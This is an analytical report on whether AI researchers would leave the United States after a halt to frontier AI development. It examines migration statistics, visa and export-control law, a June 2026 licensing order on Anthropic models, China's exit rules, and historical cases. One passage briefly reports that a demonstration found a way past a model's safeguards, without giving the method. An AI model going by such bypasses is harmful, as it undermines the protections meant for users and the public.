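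In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that three headhunters in China and San Francisco had helped more than 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous twelve months. They had arranged fewer than ten such moves in the twelve months before that, according to the Korean journalist 이 in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*. The count covers only these three recruiters' placements, though InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) presents it as covering everyone who moved.

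By an estimate scaled up to the full conference, about 3,100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working in the United States in 2025. At the follow-up's rate of 1.7% a year, about 50 of them would move to China in a normal year, and the uncertainty in that rate gives a range of about 30 to 100. Thirty moves through three headhunters would therefore fit a year with no change, though recruiters may also place people who don't publish at NeurIPS. The tripling might mean that more people are leaving, or only that Chinese companies started paying these headhunters.

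The seniority of returnees has probably changed more than their number. Besides Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu, The Business Times' *归国者* names Zhou Hao, who led reinforcement learning work on Google's Gemini and joined Alibaba in January 2026, though it describes the number of returnees as still fairly small.

Recruiters also respond quickly to layoffs. Mint reports that when Meta said in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, Beijing headhunter Allen Sun promptly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters. Some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. An American halt would put far more people with frontier experience on the market at once, and headhunters like Sun would presumably arrive within days.

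### What researchers say they would do

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) conducted the fullest survey of AI researchers' plans to move, *Skilled and Mobile*. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 524 (17%) replied. Respondents named the countries they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to, for work or study, within three years. Among people outside the United States, 58% named it, followed by 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France. Few respondents overall named China, but 53% of those with a Chinese first degree did.

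Of the 209 respondents in the United States, 37% said they had no likely destination, and the other 63% each gave themselves at least a 25% chance of moving to another country within three years. If those chances had been accurate, at least 16% of the 209 would have left in that time (0.63 × 0.25), compared with about 7% at the leaving rate from the follow-up. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups and the pandemic, which began months after the survey, but people probably also overestimate how likely they are to move. Respondents could pick several countries, so their answers are better for comparing destinations than for predicting how many people will leave.

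Intentions at graduation are much more reliable. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*, 72.0% of new foreign doctoral graduates planned to stay in the United States in 2018 and 71.2% in 2019. About 73% of foreign science and engineering doctoral graduates from 2017 to 2019 were there in 2023. Graduating students usually have a job offer or are looking for one, so their plans are concrete. By 2024 the share planning to stay had risen to 75.8%.

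Surveys of Chinese doctoral students differ widely on how many plan to return home. Mint reports that in a census of people earning American doctorates, four in five of the 6,700 Chinese citizens who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024 intended to stay in the United States. It also reports a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, in which 59% planned to return home in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. Even the 2024 figure is nearly twice the share implied by the census. LinkedIn surveyed students in many countries who had not yet graduated, and people who answer a recruitment platform's questions may be unusually interested in moving. The 21-point rise is notable, but the census is the better source for the share who plan to return.

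Feeling unwelcome is also a poor predictor of leaving. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving, but far fewer leave in any one year.

### What they look for in a country

Zwetsloot and colleagues asked respondents which factors mattered when they considered working in another country. Respondents could select any number of factors and did not rank them, so the percentages show what share of respondents cared about each factor, not how strongly they cared.

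| Factor | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the country | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move there | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

The last figure rises to 40% among people in the United States who earned their first degree elsewhere. Of all respondents in the United States, 69% called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, the highest share of any country.

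Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes for *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020). Among those who had left the United States, 58% cited job opportunities abroad as a reason, 57% cited family and friends, and 33% cited the American immigration system.

A halt would affect the factor that nearly everyone ticked, the professional environment. San Francisco has the best environment in the world for training large models, but if that work became illegal there, the best one would be abroad. The other factors would mostly still favour staying, because a researcher's friends, house and children's schools would still be there. The survey doesn't show which would matter more, because nobody asked respondents what they would do if their own field were banned.

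ByteDance and Tencent have already offered researchers returning to China control of whole research organisations, according to 이. Returnees told Mint that Chinese employees in the United States found it hard to reach leadership positions. Headhunters told the Financial Times that some Chinese offers are worth more than Silicon Valley salaries after tax and living costs. However, American companies still generally pay much more and demand shorter hours, according to Mint. Other researchers want to return to be near ageing parents.

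This pull works mainly on people from China. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that China has had little success attracting other nationalities, despite a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. In a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, cited by Zwetsloot and colleagues, more than 60% expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

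### Leaving, never coming, and staying in China

Headlines about a Chinese "exodus" or "talent reversal" often combine three trends. Some researchers leave the United States, some who would once have gone there no longer do, and a larger share of those who study in China build their careers there. Only the first trend takes experience from American laboratories to other countries.

According to Stanford figures that 이 quotes, the number of scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and then left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and 67% of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong. These counts cover scientists in all fields, not just AI. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States also grew, so the share who left rose by less.

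The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, as reported by The Business Times, found that 12% of Chinese researchers with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. If 10% of the other 88% had returned over those six years, the rate in the Carnegie follow-up, the share would have reached about 21%. The remaining seven points may reflect recent graduates returning sooner, or Chinese universities publishing more papers, which brings more of their professors into the sample.

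The fall in arrivals is much larger. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply to American doctoral programmes, down from about 50% before the pandemic. This is one adviser's estimate for one university, but Tsinghua has long supplied many of the Chinese researchers in American AI. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* reports that foreign enrolment in science and engineering degrees at American institutions also fell, by 9% between 2024 and 2025. Some of those students will have gone to other countries. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of foreign students in all subjects fell by 3% in the United States and rose by 85% in Canada, 72% in Britain and 63% in Germany.

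Far more of the AI researchers who studied in China now work there. The share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions fell from 56% in 2019 to 21% in 2025, mainly because so many of the newer authors never left China. China's education ministry reported 535,600 returning students in 2025, up from 415,600 in 2023, but that count covers graduates of every level and subject, so it doesn't show how many AI researchers returned.

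The three trends have different consequences for an American halt. A researcher who went home last year took some know-how along, and a halt can't cause a departure that has already happened. Students who never came don't know the American laboratories' methods, but their absence leaves fewer foreign staff who might later take those methods home. Everyone who stayed in China adds to the workforce that an American halt would not affect.

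### Which figures predate the visa changes

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, and tightened student visas around the same time. Most of the evidence on how often AI researchers move between countries predates these changes.

| Evidence | Period it describes | Leaving rate per year | Before the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
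| CSET, Chinese AI doctorates | Up to the late 2010s | 1.9% | Yes |
| NCSES, Chinese doctorates in all sciences | Graduated 2017–19, located February 2023 | 3.7% | Yes |
| Shvadron and colleagues, AI doctorates including Americans | Up to 2024 | 1.5% to 2.4% | Yes |
| Sheehan and Zhuang, Chinese-origin AI researchers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.3% | Almost entirely |
| Interface, US workers of all kinds | 2021 to September 2025 | Perhaps 0.4% to 0.9% | Almost entirely |
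| Three headhunters, moves to China | April 2025 to April 2026 | Count only | Partly |

*Skilled and Mobile* is even older, and the census of new graduates stops in 2024. The clearest early sign is a fall in student arrivals. Interface reports that they fell by 46% from India and 26% from China in a year, though cuts to American science funding may explain part of that. No comparable figure exists for people already working in American laboratories. Stricter rules might drive some of them out, but might also make others reluctant to leave jobs they could not easily return to.

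An analyst could estimate the current leaving rate by repeating the Carnegie follow-up with a larger group. The 2025 data contain about 1,250 US-based authors with first degrees from China. Looking them all up again after twelve months would measure a 2.3% rate to within about one percentage point, which is enough to detect a doubling of the rate. That is slightly more precise than the original follow-up, which covered 100 people over six years.

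## Laws and contracts that limit researchers' movement

After a halt, American law would give many foreign researchers reasons to leave and put few obstacles in their way. Chinese authorities can legally stop researchers at the border. Most legal tools now in use restrict things such as staying in a country, seeing certain technology or doing certain work, rather than travel.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Probable effect in a halt |
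|---|---|---|---|
| US work visas | Foreign staff without permanent residence | Staying after the job ends | Pushes people out |
| US entry limits on Chinese graduate students | Chinese citizens with ties to certain institutions | Entering on a student or exchange visa | Keeps newcomers out and makes departures permanent |
| US export licences | Employers of foreign persons | Showing staff controlled technology | Pushes people out, though they learn less first |
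| US-persons rules | US citizens and permanent residents anywhere | Certain work abroad | Holds back the work but not the person |
| Chinese exit rules | Chinese citizens in China | Leaving the country | Holds people in |
| Non-competes and paid notice | Staff outside California | Joining a rival for up to two years | Delays a move |
| Trade-secret law | Anyone who takes secrets | Copying and using them | Protects files much better than it protects memories |

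### Visas when the job ends

Foreign engineers who are not yet permanent residents usually hold an H-1B visa or an O-1, which is for people of extraordinary ability. Both depend on the employer that applied for them. When the job ends, federal regulations allow the engineer up to 60 days to find another employer willing to apply, change to another immigration status or leave the country. Recent graduates working on a student visa may spend 90 days unemployed in total, or 150 if they have the extension for science and engineering degrees. These limits don't apply to citizens or permanent residents.

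If a halt led laboratories to lay people off, the 60 days would begin for hundreds of people at about the same time, and many of them would apply for the same jobs around San Francisco. People who wanted to wait and see whether the halt lasted would have two months to decide, while foreign recruiters were already contacting them. The government could largely remove this pressure by lengthening the period or issuing work permits that don't depend on an employer. Laboratories could also keep employing people on work the halt allowed, such as running existing models.

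President Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee on new petitions only, for twelve months unless he extended the order, so it may no longer be in force. Immigration officials then explained that it applied to workers outside the United States, so an employer does not owe it when hiring someone from another American company or a student already in the country. The fee therefore does not push out anyone who already works at an American laboratory, but it makes leaving harder to reverse, because an employer would probably have to pay it to bring a researcher back on a new petition. Frontier laboratories could easily afford the fee, but many universities and start-ups could not.

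An older restriction, a proclamation of May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from entering the US for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It doesn't cover undergraduates or permanent residents. According to Infocom, the US government justifies these limits by the risk of technology transfer. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

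These limits apply mainly at the border. A student whose visa has expired can usually finish a degree in the United States but needs a new visa to return from a trip abroad, and an officer may refuse it. Some students therefore skip visits home.

### When showing someone technology counts as an export

Export law can restrict what a foreign researcher sees even when nothing is sent abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. The employer must get any licence required, and semiconductor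 makers have long applied for licences to employ Chinese engineers.

The rule has large gaps for AI. It does not cover published information or ordinary university research, which exempts nearly everything in a conference paper. It applies only to technology under a specific control, and no entry on the American control list covers methods of training language models as such. Being able to look at something is not a release either. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in 2016 that even "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count.

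The Biden administration came closest to a standing control in January 2025, when it put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule, which is why Harvard Law Review describes it as already rescinded. A new rule effective November 19, 2026 formally repealed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule removes the entry for model weights but tightens controls on chips and on renting computing power to Chinese companies. An American laboratory that hires a foreign researcher therefore needs no export licence for its models unless the government writes to it individually to require one.

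### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 was the more powerful model and was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, while Fable 5 was a version with safeguards for general use.

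Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* reports that researchers at Amazon had raised the concern and that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it turned both models off for every customer.

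Anthropic said that the order covered its own foreign employees and that it was complying. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that many of them would be unable to access the models. NDTV, citing the New York Times, described panic inside the company and said managers' explanations changed several times. Nearly a week later, one employee was still asking colleagues whether anyone knew what to believe.

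On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter and notes that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, then, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the more dangerous model but not the safer one. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. (S&P Global (2026) describes the controls as only "partially reversed" after about two and a half weeks, but that fits the letter of June 26 and not the one of June 30.)

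The number of people affected depends on the order's wording. Anthropic's statement refers to "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes a Chinese citizen with a green card, but the letter uses "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. Counting every foreign-born employee would therefore overstate the order's reach, perhaps by a lot, because many senior researchers have lived in the United States long enough to get permanent residence.

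Lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about items that could reach foreign military intelligence services. That rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress told the department that the order "raises important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government has since withdrawn the order, so a court may never rule on it.

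These objections are strongest for customers, who never see Fable 5's weights or code when they type a question into it. Harvard Law Review makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, because giving a person the weights probably is a release of technology. A court would therefore be most likely to uphold the part of the order that mattered most to researchers.

The government could do the same again overnight. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

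The order lasted eighteen days, which is too short to show whether foreign staff would have left. A longer order would probably have pushed some of them out, because a researcher who cannot use the company's best models cannot do much of the job, and the order did not stop anyone from resigning and flying home. It also could not remove the knowledge they already had. An order like this would reduce the know-how that leaves during a halt only if the government issued it well beforehand, so that foreign staff had less to take with them. If the government issued it on the same day as the halt, it would mostly give them another reason to leave.

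### Excluding foreign staff or vetting them

The argument for keeping foreign staff away from frontier models is the risk of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how the laboratories are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that states or competitors could pressure staff after they joined.

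In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while setting up a company in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and officials can threaten their relatives in China. Supporters of excluding Chinese citizens can reasonably argue that even an honest employee may be unable to refuse to help.

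One of Gold's sources said that officials discussing the June 2026 executive order on AI considered banning foreign nationals from working on the most capable models, but never put the ban in a draft.

In a July 2026 Just Security article, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue that laboratories can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 600 are foreign persons, and that two foreign persons and one American are passing secrets to another state. Excluding all foreign persons would remove two of the three, along with 598 innocent people. Vetting all staff, with a process that catches half of the guilty and wrongly rejects 2% of the innocent, would remove one or two of the three and about 20 innocent people.

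Exclusion removes more spies in this example, but it does far worse once the 598 are counted, because some of them will legally take what they know to a competitor abroad. The choice depends heavily on how much damage one insider can do. A laboratory that cannot stop insiders from copying its weights has a better case for exclusion than one that keeps them on servers few people can access. Vetting can also miss people whom a state recruits after they are hired, which is presumably why Anthropic monitors current staff as well as checking applicants.

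Vetting also suits a country that expects to halt, because it leaves the government with an up-to-date record of who knows what and doesn't scatter the people the government most needs to stay in touch with.

### China's exit rules

China's official exit rules are narrower than many press accounts suggest. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued them on July 31, 2026, and they took effect on September 15. According to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*, they let government agencies stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken the rules on export control or on importing and exporting technology in a way that could harm industrial or technological security. State media use nearly the same words, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which cites the state-run China Daily, says that suspicion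 of a violation is enough.

Under a separate provision, Chinese citizens who return after illegal acts abroad that harmed national security or interests can face an exit ban of six months to three years, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*. This could deter researchers who have already left from returning, even to visit family, if they fear that an official might one day call their work on frontier models harmful.

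Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* says the authorities may ban people from leaving simply for possessing sensitive technological knowledge. The wording that state media quote does not go this far, and ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also ties the bans to illegal activities. The difference may be small in practice. China has required export licences for some kinds of AI since 2020, so an official could treat an engineer's plan to join a foreign laboratory as an intended violation of those rules.

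Reports that leading AI staff need permission to travel rest on unnamed sources. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had begun requiring people they considered strategically important, including staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Channel 24, a Ukrainian outlet, presents this as part of the September rules, but Bloomberg's report came out two months before the State Council issued them. The published rules also restrict travel only after a violation, whereas the reported practice applies to people because of their job. The approval requirement would make emigrating much harder if it also covered families, since few people emigrate without their spouse and children.

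The best-documented case predates the new rules. Herald Business, citing the Financial Times, says that in March 2026 the authorities barred two co-founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving China while officials reviewed Meta's bid for the company. The government later blocked the sale. China's 2012 law on exit and entry already let officials stop anyone whose departure might endanger national security, so the new rules mostly make an existing power explicit.

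The rules would favour China whether it or the United States halted frontier AI development. If China halted, officials could keep its researchers at home by calling their departure a violation of technology rules. If the United States halted, Chinese researchers there could still return, but some would hesitate because they might not be able to leave again.

### The rule on American help for Chinese chip plants

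The United States has already restricted people's work abroad without restricting their travel. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China without a licence. The term covered American citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. The rule applied to logic chips with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, and to memory chips above certain densities. Support included shipping or servicing equipment, or helping others to do so. A citizen could still live and work in Shanghai, as long as the work did not help an advanced plant.

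The rule on US persons took effect on October 12, and within days the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Lam Research and KLA, two American equipment makers, withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of memory chips. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop developing components and machines. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month, who had to choose between their jobs and their US legal status. Some gave up their posts, but Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, kept his and had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025, according to the company's annual report.

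Nobody knows how many people did what Yin did. The known cases are mostly executives, because Chinese listed companies publish their executives' nationalities. A lower-ranking engineer could have changed nationality or kept working without anyone reporting it.

A government that halted development could copy the rule and forbid its citizens to train models above the threshold anywhere. That would probably deter many Americans, who would risk prison on their next visit home. But it would miss many foreign researchers, the group most likely to leave. A researcher on an H-1B visa counts as a US person only while in the United States, and a permanent resident can surrender a green card. Deemed-export rules apply to foreign persons but exempt citizens and permanent residents, so a government that wanted to cover everyone would need both kinds of rule.

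The statute behind the 2022 rule lets the government control what Americans do abroad in connection with a short list of subjects, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military or intelligence services. The department justified the chip rule on the grounds that advanced chips are used in weapons. That justification would be harder to apply to a start-up in Paris that trains a general-purpose model, so Congress would probably have to extend the list.

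### Non-competes, paid notice and trade secrets

Employment contracts do little to hold researchers at the main American laboratories, because California law voids non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a rival. The state's courts also refuse to block a move merely because researchers would find it hard to do the new job without using what they learned in the old one. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court struck down the ban and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

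British courts enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its London staff to non-competes of six months to a year on full pay. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the methods a researcher knows after a twelve-month non-compete would need three times as much computation as current ones. The clauses therefore provide a useful but temporary delay.

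Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who handle secrets. The employer has to pay monthly compensation, and if it misses three months, the worker can ask a court to end the restriction.

After a halt, these clauses could weaken just when a government wanted them. A laboratory that no longer trains frontier models has less of a business to protect and less money to pay people to stay idle. A government that wanted the delay could pay for it, since a year's salary for a few hundred researchers would cost much less than the hardware involved.

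Trade-secret law applies more widely but covers a narrower kind of conduct. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American court can restrict a former employee's new job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, and "not merely on the information the person knows". Ding's case and xAI's 2025 suit against a former engineer both depended on files, and neither would have been brought over what the engineers remembered alone. xAI alleged that its engineer had copied confidential material before moving to OpenAI, and the judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there.

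The law is even weaker against researchers who have moved abroad. The act covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if part of the theft happened in the United States. But an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. A researcher sued after moving there would mainly lose the chance to return to the United States.

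### The right to leave a country

If these limits proved too weak, a government might consider forbidding researchers to leave. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict that right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The United States, Britain and most other countries have ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

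In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its aim, and that officials must justify it for the individual concerned. As an example, it said that a state would fail this test if it stopped people from leaving merely because they held state secrets. A rule that kept every AI researcher in the country would fail for the same reason. A ban of a few months on one named person would stand a much better chance if there were evidence that the person planned to give a laboratory's secrets to a foreign government, and if the person could appeal.

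The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a company that designed rockets, and after he left, the authorities refused him a passport to visit his sick father in Germany. The court ruled against Russia, partly because he could have passed on anything confidential without travelling. That reasoning applies to a training recipe, which a researcher can email. It applies less well to an experienced engineer's judgement, because people need to work alongside the engineer to benefit from it, so a government could argue that a travel ban is more justified in that case. Remote work undermines this argument, since an engineer can now advise a foreign laboratory by video every day.

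American law gives the government a few powers to stop people from leaving the country. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. Revoking a US passport would not stop a foreign researcher, who travels on a foreign one. But immigration regulations allow officials to keep foreigners in the country if they have national-defence information and seem likely to disclose it. This rule might not cover a private company's training methods.

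The government held Qian Xuesen this way during the Cold War. Qian, a Chinese rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and tried to go home. Officials kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him leave in 1955 during talks over American airmen held in China. He later led China's missile programme.

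## Earlier cases in which scientists lost support for their field at home

Existing laws would let most researchers leave after a halt, so the share who left would depend mainly on how many wanted to. The nearest evidence comes from scientists in other fields who lost their funding, jobs or permission to do their work. When the United States restricted funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, few scientists went abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, far more scientists seem to have changed occupation than moved to another country. Most of the academics whom Nazi Germany dismissed did emigrate, but they were escaping persecution as well as unemployment.

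### Stem-cell research in the United States

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and making a new embryonic line usually meant destroying an embryo. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money, and adult stem-cell research remained eligible for federal funding. But the federal government funded most basic biomedical research at universities. Bush had spoken of more than 60 existing lines, but five years later the government had approved only 21. President Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

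Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and scientists in less contentious biomedical fields the following January. He received usable answers from 365 people in the first group and 1,029 in the second. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*).

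Heads of stem-cell laboratories were also 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received any job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), a blog post that quotes Levine's article in *Nature Biotechnology*. About 12% had offers from both home and abroad. That was 7.5 times the rate in other fields, which was therefore about 1.6%.

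Job offers don't show whether scientists wanted to leave, and leading stem-cell scientists would have received more of them under any policy because their field was new and fashionable. Levine's regression on plans to leave partly addresses these problems, because some American states banned embryo research or cloning outright. Stem-cell scientists in those states rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than colleagues elsewhere did, after adjusting for age, tenure and other differences. In the remaining states, where only the federal funding limit applied, they were not clearly more likely than other biologists to plan a move. Legal bans apparently unsettled scientists more than the loss of federal money did, and a halt to frontier AI development would be a ban. However, scientists in a restrictive state could move to another state, which is much easier than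 emigrating.

Few of them emigrated. The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from the University of California at San Francisco to Britain in 2001. He decided to go before Bush announced the policy, saying that political uncertainty threatened his research. Addresses on scientists' papers from 1998 to 2008 show that, among researchers on human embryonic cells who moved to a new city, the share going abroad rose in 2003 and soon fell back. The rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

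California probably kept some of them in the country. In November 2004, the state's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Among the same researchers, the share of movers from outside California who chose the state rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to about 7%. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the state's new institute made its first grants only in April 2006, so some scientists moved in expectation of funding. Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* reports critics' view that California would have led in stem-cell jobs anyway, which is plausible given its biotechnology industry.

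Other scientists had good reasons to stay. They could keep using the approved lines or switch to adult cells. Those with tenure, and those over 55, were less likely to plan a move. When Levine asked what would matter most in choosing a new institution, 37% of laboratory heads named the strength of the collaborator network and 15% named state funding. Scientists could also get around the limit by working with foreign collaborators. Furman, Murray and Stern found that the policy's effect on American output weakened in later years, and that papers written with foreign collaborators showed no long-term decline.

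*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, a later study, found that these scientists tended to prefer countries with permissive rules, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Chinese AI companies have also had difficulty recruiting people of other nationalities.

### Soviet scientists after 1991

The Soviet Union's successor states stopped paying for most scientific fields, though they did not forbid any that mattered to ordinary scientists. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Some scientists earned $7 a month, according to interviews by Ganguli (2011) for *Saving Soviet Science*, and others went unpaid for long periods.

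Many left science within two years. By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 6.5% at the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research, by 31% in industrial science and by 35% in universities. These figures include both emigrants and people who took other jobs, but the second group seems to have been much larger. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that tens of thousands of weapons specialists left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, and that few sold secrets.

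Soviet mathematicians were among the scientists best able to emigrate, since they needed no laboratory and could publish from anywhere. More than 1,000 left, nearly a tenth of the total, and many settled in the United States. If a tenth left over ten years, about 1% left each year, less than half the rate at which Chinese-origin AI researchers ordinarily leave the United States. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet mathematicians were leaving their own country and many of the Chinese researchers were returning to theirs. The Soviet figure may also be inflated, since the government had restricted emigration for decades and some who left in the 1990s would have gone earlier if allowed. American-born AI researchers might be equally reluctant to emigrate.

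Counts of weapons scientists who emigrated are much less reliable. The bioweapons programme Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an American official as saying that about 300 of its former scientists emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of its institutes, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

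For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to say so, while past work on weapons made no difference.

Many of the respondents had never worked on weapons, although the journal's abstract calls them weapons scientists. The nuclear ministry also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the people who had designed Soviet nuclear weapons. Eleven years after the Soviet collapse, a fifth of the scientists said they would consider such a job, but as far as anyone could tell, few had left to take one.

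Know-how could also leave the former Soviet Union without scientists emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that foreign governments were increasingly sending their own specialists to train at institutes there. In July 1998 the Russian government closed one such course, for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Counting emigrants would miss this kind of training, as well as remote advice from AI researchers who stayed at home after a halt.

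### What the grants changed

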